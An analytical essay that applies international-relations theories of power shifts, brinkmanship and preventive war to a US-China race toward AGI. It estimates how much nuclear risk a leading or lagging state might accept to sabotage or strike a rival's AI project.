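Power transition theory traces the danger to the rising state rather than the declining one. A. F. K. Organski introduced the theory in 1958 and developed it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). In their account, the dominant state sets up an international order that suits it, and a rising state may be unhappy with its place in that order. The rising state has to accept that place while it is weak, but the danger comes when it draws level with the dominant state and can fight for a better one.

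Copeland objects that a rising state has no reason to attack before it has finished rising, because it will get what it wants more easily if it waits, whether that is security or status. He also argues that Germany was hardly a challenger just reaching equality, since Organski and Kugler's own figures put it ahead of Britain by 1913 and well ahead by 1939. Organski and Kugler answer that the relevant comparison is between coalitions, and that both wars began before Germany's side had overtaken the other. DiCicco and Levy (1999) review this research in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*. They credit it with real progress but find it weak on when wars begin and who starts them.

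The two theories differ most clearly on a laggard that is catching up. Suppose China were a year behind in AI and gaining. Under power transition theory, China would be a dissatisfied challenger, and the danger would grow as it approached equality. Copeland would expect China to be patient and the danger to come from the United States.

### Attitudes to risk

Kim and Morrow (1992) argue in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that a shift in power does not by itself give states a reason to fight, because the rising state can demand more and the declining state can concede more as the balance changes. In their model, whether states fight depends on how each one judges the changing risks of war.

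The lecture notes *War and Power*, from Florida State University, work through a version of the model. Time runs from −1 to 1, and the two states are equally strong at 0. Whenever the rising state makes a challenge, the declining state can resist, which means war, or give way and go on giving way. It resists until the time

1 − k√(C/γ),

where C is the cost of war to it, γ (gamma) is the speed at which its rival is gaining, and k depends on its attitude to risk. For a state that is indifferent to risk, k is about 3.46.

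Suppose control of everything in dispute for the whole period is worth 2, and γ is 0.5. If war costs 0.02, the declining state resists until time 0.31, well after its rival has overtaken it. If war costs 0.08, it gives way from time −0.39, while it is still the stronger of the two. Above a certain cost, it never resists. Whatever the state's attitude to risk, that limit is at most about 17 percent of the value of the whole prize, and a nuclear war would cost far more.

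The rising state can work out when its rival will give way, and could wait until then. It fights earlier only if waiting is too unpleasant. Kim and Morrow find that it is generally more willing to fight if it accepts risk more readily, is less satisfied with its present position, expects war to do it less damage, or is rising more slowly. A fast rise therefore gives the declining state reason to resist for longer, but gives the rising state more reason to wait.

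Fogg's MIT student thesis, *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (2009), suggests which effect is stronger in practice. Using data on nearly all pairs of states from 1821 to 2001, it finds that faster shifts in power make war more likely, and that the state seeking to change the existing order does not usually provoke the war. But its measure of power combines factors such as population and industry, so we may learn little from it about a shift caused by software.

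The model is less helpful on whether a declining state is more dangerous under cautious or bold leaders. Kim and Morrow conclude that, except in extreme cases, a more cautious state resists for longer. *War and Power* gets roughly the opposite result with a different formula for how much the state values each outcome, and its author finds no decisive reason to prefer either formula. The model is therefore a poor basis for predicting that a cautious government in Beijing or Washington would let an AI race go against it.

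Kim and Morrow argue that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody, but that shifts in power cause small wars, some of which grow when other powers join in. On this view, the First World War began as an Austrian attack on Serbia and then spread, whereas Copeland thinks German leaders wanted the larger war. Kim and Morrow's account is more worrying for an AI race, because a government could start a major war without wanting one, by ordering a strike on a data centre that it expected to stay limited.

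### How well the theory fits other cases

Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, makes the most detailed criticism of Copeland, partly over his choice of cases. Copeland studied major wars and crises, which cannot show how often a declining state starts neither. Lee instead studied twelve large shifts in economic power between pairs of great powers from 1860 to 1945, whether or not they led to war.

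Copeland's theory correctly predicted both whether war would occur and who would start it in four of the twelve cases. Power transition theory was right in two, and Lee estimates that coin tosses would be right in about three. Copeland's theory did well in the four cases where the declining state had a large military advantage, since that state attacked in three of them. But the theory implies that declining states without that advantage should stay at peace when there are several great powers, and only one of those eight cases passed without war. In three of the eight, the declining state attacked. Japan did so twice, against Russia in 1904 and the United States in 1941.

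The test counts against Copeland's theory more than it should. Four of the twelve cases are different pairs of states in the First World War, so a single war counts four times. In these cases, Germany was declining relative to Russia but rising relative to Britain and France. If Copeland is right that German leaders were thinking mainly of Russia, Germany's wars with Britain and France were side effects of the decision to fight Russia. All twelve cases also date from periods with several great powers and no nuclear rivals, so they cannot test his claim about two-power systems.

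Lee also objects that equal armies do not always fight long wars, because a clever plan can bring a quick victory. Lee's other objection is that a rising state facing a much stronger rival should be eager to make concessions, so Copeland needs to explain why diplomacy fails. The commitment problem provides that explanation, since concessions made today do not guarantee good treatment later.

Copeland's later work, which he calls "dynamic realism", centres on the same trade-off, which Responsible Statecraft describes as a tension between the risk of spirals of misunderstanding and the risk of doing too little to build up power. This work has had a mixed reception too. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on a later book about trade and war, the reviewer Fordham found its ambitious claims "not persuasive". Copeland wrote a detailed response, but defending that book does not answer Lee's results.

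Lee's own explanation is that a declining state attacks if it has a plan that depends on surprise and a weakness in the enemy's defences. All five states with such a plan attacked. The plan will stop working once the rival is strong enough to cover the weakness, so the state has to use it soon. The state also has to keep the plan secret, which leads the rival to underestimate the state and offer too little in negotiations. Secret access to a rival's data centres would have both features. A state with such access might expect the rival's next AI model to find and close the gap.

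### A leader about to be caught and a laggard about to be left behind

AI counts as potential power in Copeland's scheme. It affects how powerful a state expects to become, while the state's present forces determine what it can do now. A state's rank in AI therefore does not show how dangerous it is under the theory. The table assumes that the United States keeps its present military advantage over China.

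| Situation | Expected decline | Present military position | What Copeland's theory suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States leads in AI, but China is about to catch up | Moderate, unless China is expected to pull far ahead | Stronger | A hard line, and possibly a crisis |
| China trails in AI, and the United States is about to reach AGI | Deep, if the lead keeps growing | Weaker | A strong motive, but a poor chance of winning a war |
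| China leads in AI, but the United States is about to catch up | Moderate | Weaker | The least reason to take a large risk |
| The United States trails in AI, and China is about to reach AGI | Deep, if the lead keeps growing | Stronger | The greatest danger |

If China merely caught up in AI, the United States would lose an advantage but keep the larger nuclear force. American officials would see a deeper decline only if they expected China's industry and population to carry it well past the United States. Wei reports that in 2000 Copeland advised the United States to keep engaging with China, because the United States was still far ahead in every kind of power. He thought that in ten or twenty years, American policy would depend less on Chinese goodwill than on how deep and inevitable the decline looked and how risky a hard line would be. Those twenty years have now passed. By Copeland's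 logic, a leading state that fears decline still has little reason to risk a nuclear crisis until it thinks fairly safe measures, such as restricting exports of advanced chips, have failed.

A China about to be left behind would have a stronger motive to take risks but fewer good options. An American lead of a few months would be only an oscillation in power if Chinese leaders expected to catch up, but not if they expected the lead to keep growing. Even then, sabotage or a confrontation over Taiwan would suit a weaker state better than a deliberate war. Khrushchev similarly tried to improve his position by secretly deploying missiles in Cuba, not by attacking. Copeland's theory also assumes that states care about security above all, so for it to apply, Chinese leaders would have to fear for their state's survival, not just its influence.

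Copeland's theory implies the greatest danger from a United States that has fallen behind in AI, because it would be militarily dominant and facing deep decline, like Germany in his account of 1914. The CNAS report recommends that Washington rehearse an intervention for this situation. But the United States has about six times as many warheads as China, compared with nine times as many as the Soviet Union in 1962, when Kennedy still preferred a blockade to an attack. China could destroy several American cities even if only a small part of its arsenal survived. An American president who understood this would have good reason to avoid open war, but might still approve sabotage or a blockade that could lead to one.

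## How much nuclear risk each side would rationally accept

Copeland's theory identifies which states have reason to run risks, but not how much risk would be too much. Analysts usually approach that question through brinkmanship, in which a state pressures a rival by letting the danger of nuclear war grow. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea around 1960 to solve a puzzle about nuclear threats.

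If two states can each destroy the other, neither can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because carrying out the threat would be suicide. That makes it hard to see how either could use its weapons to gain anything. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state starts or prolongs a crisis that could get out of control. The state only has to convince its rival that it will stay in a situation that might lead to nuclear war, not that it would choose one. Both states share the danger, and the first to find it intolerable gives way.

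Leaders do not have to be reckless to accept some risk of nuclear war. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes states that hate raising the risk but hate backing down even more. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell cites, found roughly this in the Cuban missile crisis. Leading officials thought nuclear war could start without anyone choosing it, and they accepted some risk of it anyway. A numerical model of the crisis by Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) suggests that the two sides came very close to the brink.

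Powell gives two conditions for brinkmanship. Both states must regard some outcome as worse than giving in, and their actions must be able to raise the chance of that outcome happening by accident. An attack on an AI project would clearly meet the second condition. The first is less certain, because a government that thought a rival's AGI would end its existence as an independent state might not regard nuclear war as worse than giving in. It could then threaten to start a nuclear war deliberately.

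Some scholars doubt the whole approach. Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, point out that Cold War strategists held two inconsistent theories. In their theory of crisis bargaining, strategists assumed that a state could exploit the danger of nuclear war for political gain, but in their theory of deterrence they started from the premise that such a war would be absurd. Later researchers also questioned the evidence for the bargaining theory.

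### Resolve and critical risk

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a 1959 lecture, describes a simple game between a state that makes a threat and its victim. The victim can comply or resist, and if it resists, the other state can accept the refusal or punish it. The victim's critical risk is the highest probability of punishment at which it should still resist. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing later used critical risk to compare the two sides in international crises.

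Powell calls much the same quantity "resolve", the largest risk of a nuclear strike that a state would run in order to prevail. Let w be the value of prevailing, s the cost of submitting and d the cost of a nuclear disaster. Resolve is then

R = (w + s)/(w + d).

If a state values prevailing at 10, submitting at -10 and a disaster at -190, its resolve is 20/200, or 10 percent. A state's resolve is higher if it would gain more by prevailing or lose more by submitting, and lower if it expects nuclear war to do it more damage.

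In Powell's model, the most dangerous crises arise when neither state knows which of them is more determined. If both knew, the less determined state would know it was going to lose and give way at once. Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which the bids are levels of risk. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run the risk at which the lower bidder drops out, so a state that knows it will lose has no reason to bid.

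States also stop well short of their full resolve, which is the highest risk they would run for a guaranteed victory. In Powell's main example, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because staying in a little longer makes the other side only somewhat more likely to quit.

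Powell (1987), in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, finds that the state with the weakest resolve sometimes prevails, and that some states are more likely to escalate against a more resolute adversary. So even if we knew which side of an AI race would accept more risk, we still wouldn't know which side would get its way.

Powell expects the balance of resolve to be clear when a regime's survival is at stake, since a government will usually run greater risks to stay in power than a foreign government will run to remove it. If Chinese leaders feared for the regime's survival and Washington understood this, the United States should make concessions before a crisis began. But American officials might think those leaders were bluffing, or doubt that they believed AGI could threaten the regime. They might also find that no concession short of stopping the AGI project would satisfy Beijing.

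### From a crisis to a preventive strike

In a brinkmanship crisis, danger builds gradually, and either state can stop it by giving way. Powell cites work by Barry Nalebuff showing that if danger builds faster, states quit sooner and run the same overall risk. A strike on a data centre does not allow this adjustment, because the attacker takes on much of the risk at once and may be unable to undo it. The attacker also has a different aim, which is to destroy something whether or not the rival backs down.

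We can still calculate a critical risk for such a strike. Let S be the value to a state of keeping its present position, D the value of its position if the rival overtakes it in overall power, and N the value of a nuclear war. If the state does nothing, the rival overtakes it with probability b. Waiting is therefore worth

S − b(S − D).

A strike prevents the overtaking with probability q, so it cuts the chance of being overtaken from b to (1 − q)b. But it leads to nuclear war with probability r. Striking is worth

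rN + (1 − r)[S − (1 − q)b(S − D)].

Setting the two amounts equal and solving for r gives the critical risk:

r* = qb(S − D) / [(S − N) − (1 − q)b(S − D)].

The numerator is what the state expects the strike to save if no nuclear war follows, and the denominator is what the state would lose if one did. If overtaking is certain without a strike and impossible after one, b and q are both 1 and the formula reduces to (S − D)/(S − N). This is Powell's resolve in different notation, and it is the most risk the state would accept for any strike, however effective.

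### Four governments

S is always 100 in the table. The other numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for the United States or China. The second laggard has a low D because it thinks its survival is at stake, and the second leader has a higher N because it thinks it can limit the damage from a nuclear war.

| Government | D | N | b | q | Critical risk | Most it would accept for any strike |
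|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard with moderate fears | 50 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 12% | 50% |
| Laggard that fears for its survival | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 51% | 90% |
| Leader about to lose its lead | 80 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 12% | 20% |
| The same leader, expecting to limit nuclear damage | 80 | 40 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 20% | 33% |

The moderate laggard and the ordinary leader would accept almost the same nuclear risk, but for different reasons. The laggard would lose much more if its rival overtook it, but it is less sure that this will happen and less confident that a strike would help. The leader is nearly certain to lose its lead and has better means of preventing that, but it could live fairly well as the second power.

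The laggard's critical risk depends mostly on how bad and how likely it thinks defeat is. Lowering D from 50 to 10 alone raises the risk it accepts from 12 to 25 percent, while raising b from 0.5 to 0.8 alone raises it to 21 percent. Together, the two changes raise it to 51 percent, because a state that expects to lose nearly everything by waiting has little left to protect. Even if this laggard thought its strike had only a one-in-ten chance of working, it would accept a risk of about 20 percent, as much as the leader that expects to limit nuclear damage.

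Greater certainty makes less difference to the leader. With D at 80 and N at 0, it would never accept more than a 20 percent risk, even for a perfect strike against a rival that was sure to overtake it. It would accept more only if it thought second place was worse, or nuclear war less bad, than these values imply. Powell treats the last possibility in the same way in his work on missile defence. A defence lowers the expected cost of a nuclear attack, so a state that has one behaves as if it were more resolute. In his examples, this makes a nuclear attack on that state more likely until the defence is nearly flawless. This can happen even when leaders judge the defence accurately, because they push harder when they have less to fear.

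All four percentages are alarmingly high, partly because of the scale. Setting D at 50 and N at 0 means that being overtaken is half as bad as nuclear war, and many people would consider it far less bad than that. If the moderate laggard considered it only a twentieth as bad, D would be 95, the laggard's critical risk would fall to 1 percent, and it would reject sabotage with even a 2 percent chance of nuclear war.

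The formula also leaves out other harm to the striker, such as conventional retaliation, sanctions, lost trade and the anger of allies. Suppose this harm comes to 5 points whenever nuclear war is avoided. The moderate laggard would then accept only about a 6 percent risk of nuclear war and the ordinary leader about 7 percent, roughly half as much as before. The frightened laggard would still accept 46 percent. At 10 points, the moderate laggard would not strike at any level of risk, and the leader would accept only 1 percent. Such harm can therefore deter a state that sees losing the race as a setback, but does little to deter a state that expects losing to destroy it.

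Another weakness is that the formula treats success and escalation as unrelated, when the rival might retaliate harder against a strike that destroyed its project than against one that failed. The attacker also has to guess every number in advance. Ellsberg concluded that estimates of payoffs and risks are so subjective that successful blackmail is an art. Judging how a nuclear power would respond to losing its most valuable data centres is subjective in the same way.

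### A small attack or a large one

A government can usually choose how much force to use. Using more makes success more likely but also raises the risk of nuclear war. Standard models of brinkmanship leave out this trade-off. Powell adds it in a later model and finds that a challenger uses less military power when the balance of resolve is more likely to favour the defender. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, states likewise choose conventional forces that affect both who would win a conflict and how likely it is to turn nuclear. That model covers disputes that matter to both sides but do not threaten their existence, so it fits the moderate laggard better than the frightened one.

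To illustrate the trade-off, suppose each of the same four governments can choose between sabotage and a missile strike. Sabotage has a 20 percent chance of working and a 2 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. A missile strike has an 80 percent chance of working and a 20 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. The example again leaves out other downsides.

| Government | Value of waiting | Value of sabotage | Value of a missile strike | Choice |
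|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggard with moderate fears | 75.0 | 78.4 | 76.0 | Sabotage |
| Laggard that fears for its survival | 28.0 | 41.6 | 68.5 | Missile strike |
| Leader about to lose its lead | 82.0 | 83.9 | 77.1 | Sabotage |
| The same leader, expecting to limit nuclear damage | 82.0 | 84.7 | 85.1 | Missile strike |

The moderate laggard would rather launch missiles than wait, but it prefers sabotage to both. We could not have inferred this from its critical risk alone. The frightened laggard strongly prefers missiles because sabotage would probably fail and leave it facing the outcome it dreads. The leader's choice is close. It would switch from sabotage to missiles if it believed it could survive a nuclear war somewhat better, but a small additional downside to open war would move it back to sabotage.

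### What counts as a loss

These calculations assume that leaders weigh gains and losses evenly. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people tend to judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now or expect to have. They feel a loss roughly twice as strongly as an equal gain. They take more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain, which is why Levy expects declining states to gamble.

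A side's critical risk can depend heavily on its reference point, the position it regards as normal. Suppose the ordinary leader counts losses double. If it regards its present lead as normal, second place and nuclear war are both losses. Doubling both leaves their ratio unchanged, so its critical risk is still 12 percent. If it has already come to terms with being second, keeping the lead is a gain of 20, while nuclear war is a loss of 80 that counts as 160. Its critical risk then falls to about 6 percent.

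People also become less sensitive as losses grow, so losing 100 feels less than five times as bad as losing 20. This makes them more willing to risk a large loss to avoid a smaller certain one. With Kahneman and Tversky's later estimate of the effect, the leader that still regards its lead as normal would accept about a 14 percent risk of nuclear war instead of 12 percent. The risk the frightened laggard would accept barely changes, because it already sees defeat as almost as bad as nuclear war.

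Both governments in an AI race could easily think they were facing a loss. American leaders are used to being ahead in technology and might regard equality with China as a defeat. Chinese leaders might fear losing a nuclear deterrent that works today. Beijing also regards Taiwan as part of China, so an American lead that put unification permanently out of reach might feel like losing territory, even though the People's Republic has never held the island. If each government thinks it is only defending what belongs to it, both may accept more risk than an outsider would expect, and each may see the other as the one seeking gains.

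Prospect theory can also predict caution, because people tend to give too much weight to small probabilities, which is one reason they buy insurance against unlikely disasters. A president might therefore give a 2 percent chance of nuclear war more weight than the formula does. The theory suggests that leaders are most willing to gamble when they see defeat as nearly certain. But it describes how individuals choose and has mostly been tested with modest sums of money, while a decision to attack a nuclear power would involve advisers, generals and intelligence agencies who might not share a reference point.

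### When a laggard gambles on unsafe technology

A state losing a technology race can take a different kind of risk by using its own system before it knows how to use it safely. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), studies when a state would do so. In its model, two states gradually learn about a powerful technology. In each period, each state can wait, use the most capable version it knows how to build, or, if it has learned enough, use a weaker version that it understands better. Greater capability improves a state's chance of winning but raises the danger of an accident that would hurt both states. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can win without that danger, so waiting has a benefit.

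The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and a disaster gives both −1. Stafford and colleagues call e "enmity", a measure of how much each state minds losing to the other. In Powell's terms, e is also a state's resolve, because losing is e times as bad as disaster. The four governments in the strike example would have e values of 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 and about 0.33.

In this model, a close race is the most dangerous only when enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning. The laggard then holds back unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard's existing technology could plausibly win, the laggard cuts corners on safety. Drawing level then reduces the danger, because the laggard can get the same performance more safely. Stafford and colleagues compare this laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but close enough to win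 by cheating. The leader may respond by taking more risk itself, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

The critical risk of a strike depends on the same combination of fear and opportunity. The frightened laggard accepts so much risk because defeat would be terrible and there is some chance of preventing it. If that chance, q, were zero, the laggard's critical risk would be zero, however desperate it was. Stafford and colleagues note the parallel with preventive attack.

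They also find that making a technology safer can increase the total danger, because states that would have waited decide to use it. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states always use their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent the laggard can hold back, and above 20 percent the leader can as well. Something similar could happen with sabotage. A government with a critical risk of 12 percent would reject an operation with a 15 percent chance of causing nuclear war. If new methods cut that chance to 10 percent, it would go ahead, and the risk it ran would rise from zero to 10 percent.

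But the model is little help in predicting whether the laggard would attack. Neither state can strike the other's project, so the laggard can only race, wait or lose. All the danger in the model comes from using the technology, so it leaves out the danger that the victim of a strike may retaliate. Stafford and colleagues also assume that disaster is always worse than losing, which rules out a government that would rather risk everything than submit. They suggest that other countries might make a race safer by helping the laggard catch up or the leader pull further ahead. Either policy could backfire if the losing state can use force. Helping the leader, for example, could convince the laggard that it had one last chance to attack.

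### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion about racing. Two states are close to deploying AGI. Whichever deploys first pays a cost I and has a probability π of getting a safe system worth V. Otherwise the system causes a catastrophe that costs each state X. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is worth

πV − (1 − π)X − I,

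while letting the other state deploy first is worth

−(1 − π)X.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. The state prefers to go first whenever V is greater than I/π, no matter how large X is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

Suppose I is 1, π is one half and X is 10. A state will rush to deploy an AGI worth more than 2, although deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the AGI is worth more than 12. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, deployment is worthwhile only above 102, but the state will still rush for anything above 2, so the greater danger makes rushing a worse choice without deterring the state.

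A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system has a 70 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50 percent chance, and X is again 10, it will deploy even if AGI is worth nothing to it, to stop the rival from deploying first. Tan calls this motive the "saviour premium". A government with the same belief might also feel justified in destroying the rival's system, though Tan's model does not include that option.

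Tan contrasts all this with a nuclear first strike. Let π now be the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, and let X be the cost of nuclear war. A state that does not attack keeps the peace, so waiting is worth zero and nothing cancels. The state should attack only if V is greater than

[I + (1 − π)X]/π.

With the same numbers as before, the prize must be worth more than 12, or more than 102 if nuclear war is ten times worse. Fear of catastrophe deters a nuclear attack but not a race to deploy AI.

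The racing result relies on the assumption that the other state will deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose before the race begins, and can stably agree to hold back if the danger of misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) reaches a conclusion between the two. In his simplest game, the United States and China would both gain most from cooperating, but each sabotages the other. New weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes make matters worse, though he thinks a sufficiently large shared danger could still make cooperation possible.

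A government considering a preventive strike on an AI project risks nuclear war if it attacks, as in a first strike, but it also risks losing the race if it waits, so peace may not preserve what it has now. The decision therefore fits neither half of Tan's comparison, and the formula for critical risk includes both N and D. If the government thinks that restraint will keep it safe from nuclear war, the scale of such a war gives it a reason not to attack, as Tan says of a first strike.

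That restraint weakens if the government thinks nuclear war may come anyway. The moderate laggard accepts a risk of about 12 percent when waiting carries no risk of nuclear war. If it sees a 10 percent chance of nuclear war from waiting, perhaps because it expects an attack once the rival has AGI, it will accept a risk of about 21 percent from a strike. If it thinks nuclear war is equally likely whether or not it strikes, N cancels out, just as X does in the race to deploy. Any chance of stopping the rival's project is then enough reason to attack, provided the strike has no other downsides.

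## The case that the laggard would take more risk

In the earlier example, the laggard that feared for its survival would accept a 51 percent risk of nuclear war, far more than either leader would. That figure depends on the laggard believing that the rival's breakthrough would be decisive, that the rival would then keep its lead for good, and that the project will be harder to stop later than it is now. A government that believed all this would see little to lose in taking a great risk, but it is unclear whether a real government would believe it.

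### Who makes the argument

The best-known version is MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025. They argued that no great power would stand by while a rival made its lead in AI insurmountable. They most wanted to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds the next. The rapid progress that might follow is often called an intelligence explosion.

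In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM against its critics by arguing that rivals would have reason to attack a superintelligence project whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that warnings, inspections and a known ladder of increasingly serious sabotage would make the danger more manageable. They also point out that the leader might lose control of its system. A promise of restraint would not reassure a laggard that feared this, because the leader could make the promise sincerely and still lose control.

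*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) addresses Americans who want a crash programme to build superintelligence before China does. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Without claiming that either assumption is true, *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if both are, China would have as much reason to attack an American project as the United States would have to start one.

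Katzke and Futerman accept that a full American nuclear retaliation would threaten China as gravely as American superintelligence would. But China might judge that it could keep a limited attack from escalating, because neither country wants a nuclear war. It would then see attacking as a possible disaster and American superintelligence as a nearly certain one. The attack could involve cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. They think the non-nuclear options might make an attack more likely, since they look safer. They also cite a war game about AI races in which the states that were behind regularly went to war, though the players faced none of the consequences of a real war.

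In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage warns about a more specific situation, in which a state's nuclear deterrent seems about to fail and the state might strike on incomplete information. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to build diplomatic and military contacts. Brundage thinks AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, so a government might believe it was about to pass a point of no return before any similar understanding existed.

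Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make the most cautious version of this argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They doubt that China or the United States would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. Still, they think a state might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI was plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They cite the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States was willing to risk war, but this precedent is weak support for an argument about laggards because the United States was by far the stronger side.

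### How decisive a breakthrough would be

Fearon's chapter in the same collection contains the most direct challenge to the laggard's fear. He argues that a nuclear-armed state could resist invasion and coercion even if only its rival had AGI. Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety depended on how its army and economy compared with its enemy's. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half South Korea's population, yet its weapons make it very dangerous to invade. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but they have given it no noticeable power to change the Kim government's behaviour. By the same reasoning, even enormous AI-driven growth would not allow the United States to conquer China.

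Fearon reasons about resolve much as Powell does. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still raise the risk of nuclear war or use a few weapons. A laggard could therefore wait to run nuclear risks until the leader made a demand that threatened its existence, instead of running them now to stop a project that might never threaten it.

This works only if enough of the laggard's weapons would survive and reach their targets. Fearon expects governments to find ways to ensure that they would:

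- If AI made the oceans transparent, China could move its missile submarines into a large lake, out of reach of ships that hunt submarines.
- If AI greatly improved missile defences, a state could use missiles that change course unpredictably, release underwater drones near ports, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the rival's country.
- If AI made command systems easier to hack, a state could cut them off from outside networks more thoroughly. A successful hack would probably disable them only for a time, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

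Turning AI's good ideas into working weapons would also take factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with each other. The delay would give the laggard more time to respond.

Fearon's argument leaves room for the laggard to lose something. AI-guided weapons could help a state take or hold territory that its rival would not risk its own cities over. If that happened around Taiwan, Chinese leaders might fear losing the island for good without fearing for China's survival. In the earlier formula, Fearon's argument implies a higher D, the value of being overtaken, but one still below S.

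Mueller's warning about mistaken beliefs still applies, and Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to strike in a crisis. They also doubt how much we can foresee, since people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear force might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon replies to such arguments that if we may attribute any power we like to superintelligence, no policy can protect us. The only sensible course would then be to destroy all work on it everywhere, including our own, since we could not trust our own leaders with it either.

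Estimates of the danger differ widely, and governments could disagree just as much. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Oscar Delaney thinks a state that alone developed superintelligence would be more likely than not to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A reader who had looked into the question replied that the chance was below 10 percent.

But even a government that feared the worst could hide its missiles better, build more of them or find other ways to deliver its warheads, all of which look safer than bombing an American data centre. The fear becomes a strong reason to attack only if the government thinks it has no time for these measures.

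### Following instead of fighting

China may also not want to stop American progress. Mueller suggests it could act as a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first, copying their work and then putting the technology to better use. An attack would interrupt the work China wanted to copy, so it would prioritize espionage. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company well enough to use it against them.

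What outsiders know of Chinese thinking fits this fairly well. In an early 2026 essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr writes that most reports on official Chinese views agree that experts there do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr accepts that these views could change if a single clear threshold became apparent.

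How well a laggard does by following the leader depends on how much the delay hurts it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind in 2025 and could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. A defender of MAIM replied that a small gap in time could become a large gap in ability once AI did the research.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has talked of doing a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. If AI did ten years of research in one year, a rival six months behind would be missing what used to take five years. At a decade a month, it would be missing sixty years of research. The gap might not last, because the laggard's own research could speed up in the same way six months later. But during those six months, the leader could build weapons or interfere with the laggard's project.

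Stealing the leader's model would narrow the gap but might not close it. IAPS notes that China has less computing power, so it might be unable to compete even with the same models. If it had a tenth of the chips, it could run only about a tenth as many copies of a stolen model that does AI research.

Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma for the leader. If espionage works, the laggard keeps up and the leader gains little from its expensive project. If the leader makes espionage impossible, the laggard loses its peaceful way of keeping up and has more reason to attack. IAPS lists weaker cybersecurity among the policies that a supporter of MAIM might recommend, because it would make the project easier to watch and to disrupt without missiles. The same weakness would let criminals and other states steal the model, so few governments are likely to choose it.

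### Acting now or later

A laggard that expects to have to attack at some point has some reason to do so early. Hendrycks and Khoja describe today's frontier projects as easy targets because the data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the best chips come from a few fragile supply chains. The leader could later protect its sites, spread the work among more of them or use AI to improve its cyber defences. Once it had superintelligence, it might be able to stop any attack. Katzke and Futerman go further, arguing that a laggard has to act before the leader's project succeeds, because rivals could not resist a decisive advantage once the leader had it.

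Waiting also has a benefit, because the laggard may learn that the danger is not real. Suppose, on the same invented scale as before, that it values its present position at 100, domination by its rival at 10 and nuclear war at 0. It thinks the rival's project has an even chance of leading to domination. Attacking now would have a 40 percent chance of stopping the project and a 5 percent chance of causing nuclear war. It could instead wait until it knows whether the danger is real, and attack only if it is.

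In this example, attacking now is better if waiting would cut the attack's chance of success from 40 percent to below about 34 percent. If the attack carried a 20 percent risk of nuclear war, the chance would have to fall below about 12 percent for attacking now to be better. A small drop in the chance of success can therefore justify low-risk sabotage today, but an early missile strike makes sense only if the laggard expects to lose most of its chance of stopping the project.

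Gradual progress also makes it harder to decide when to attack. IAPS describes how a leader could add chips and train slightly larger models in steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a large fleet of AIs building the next generation on their own would be a clear enough line, and that a threat can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

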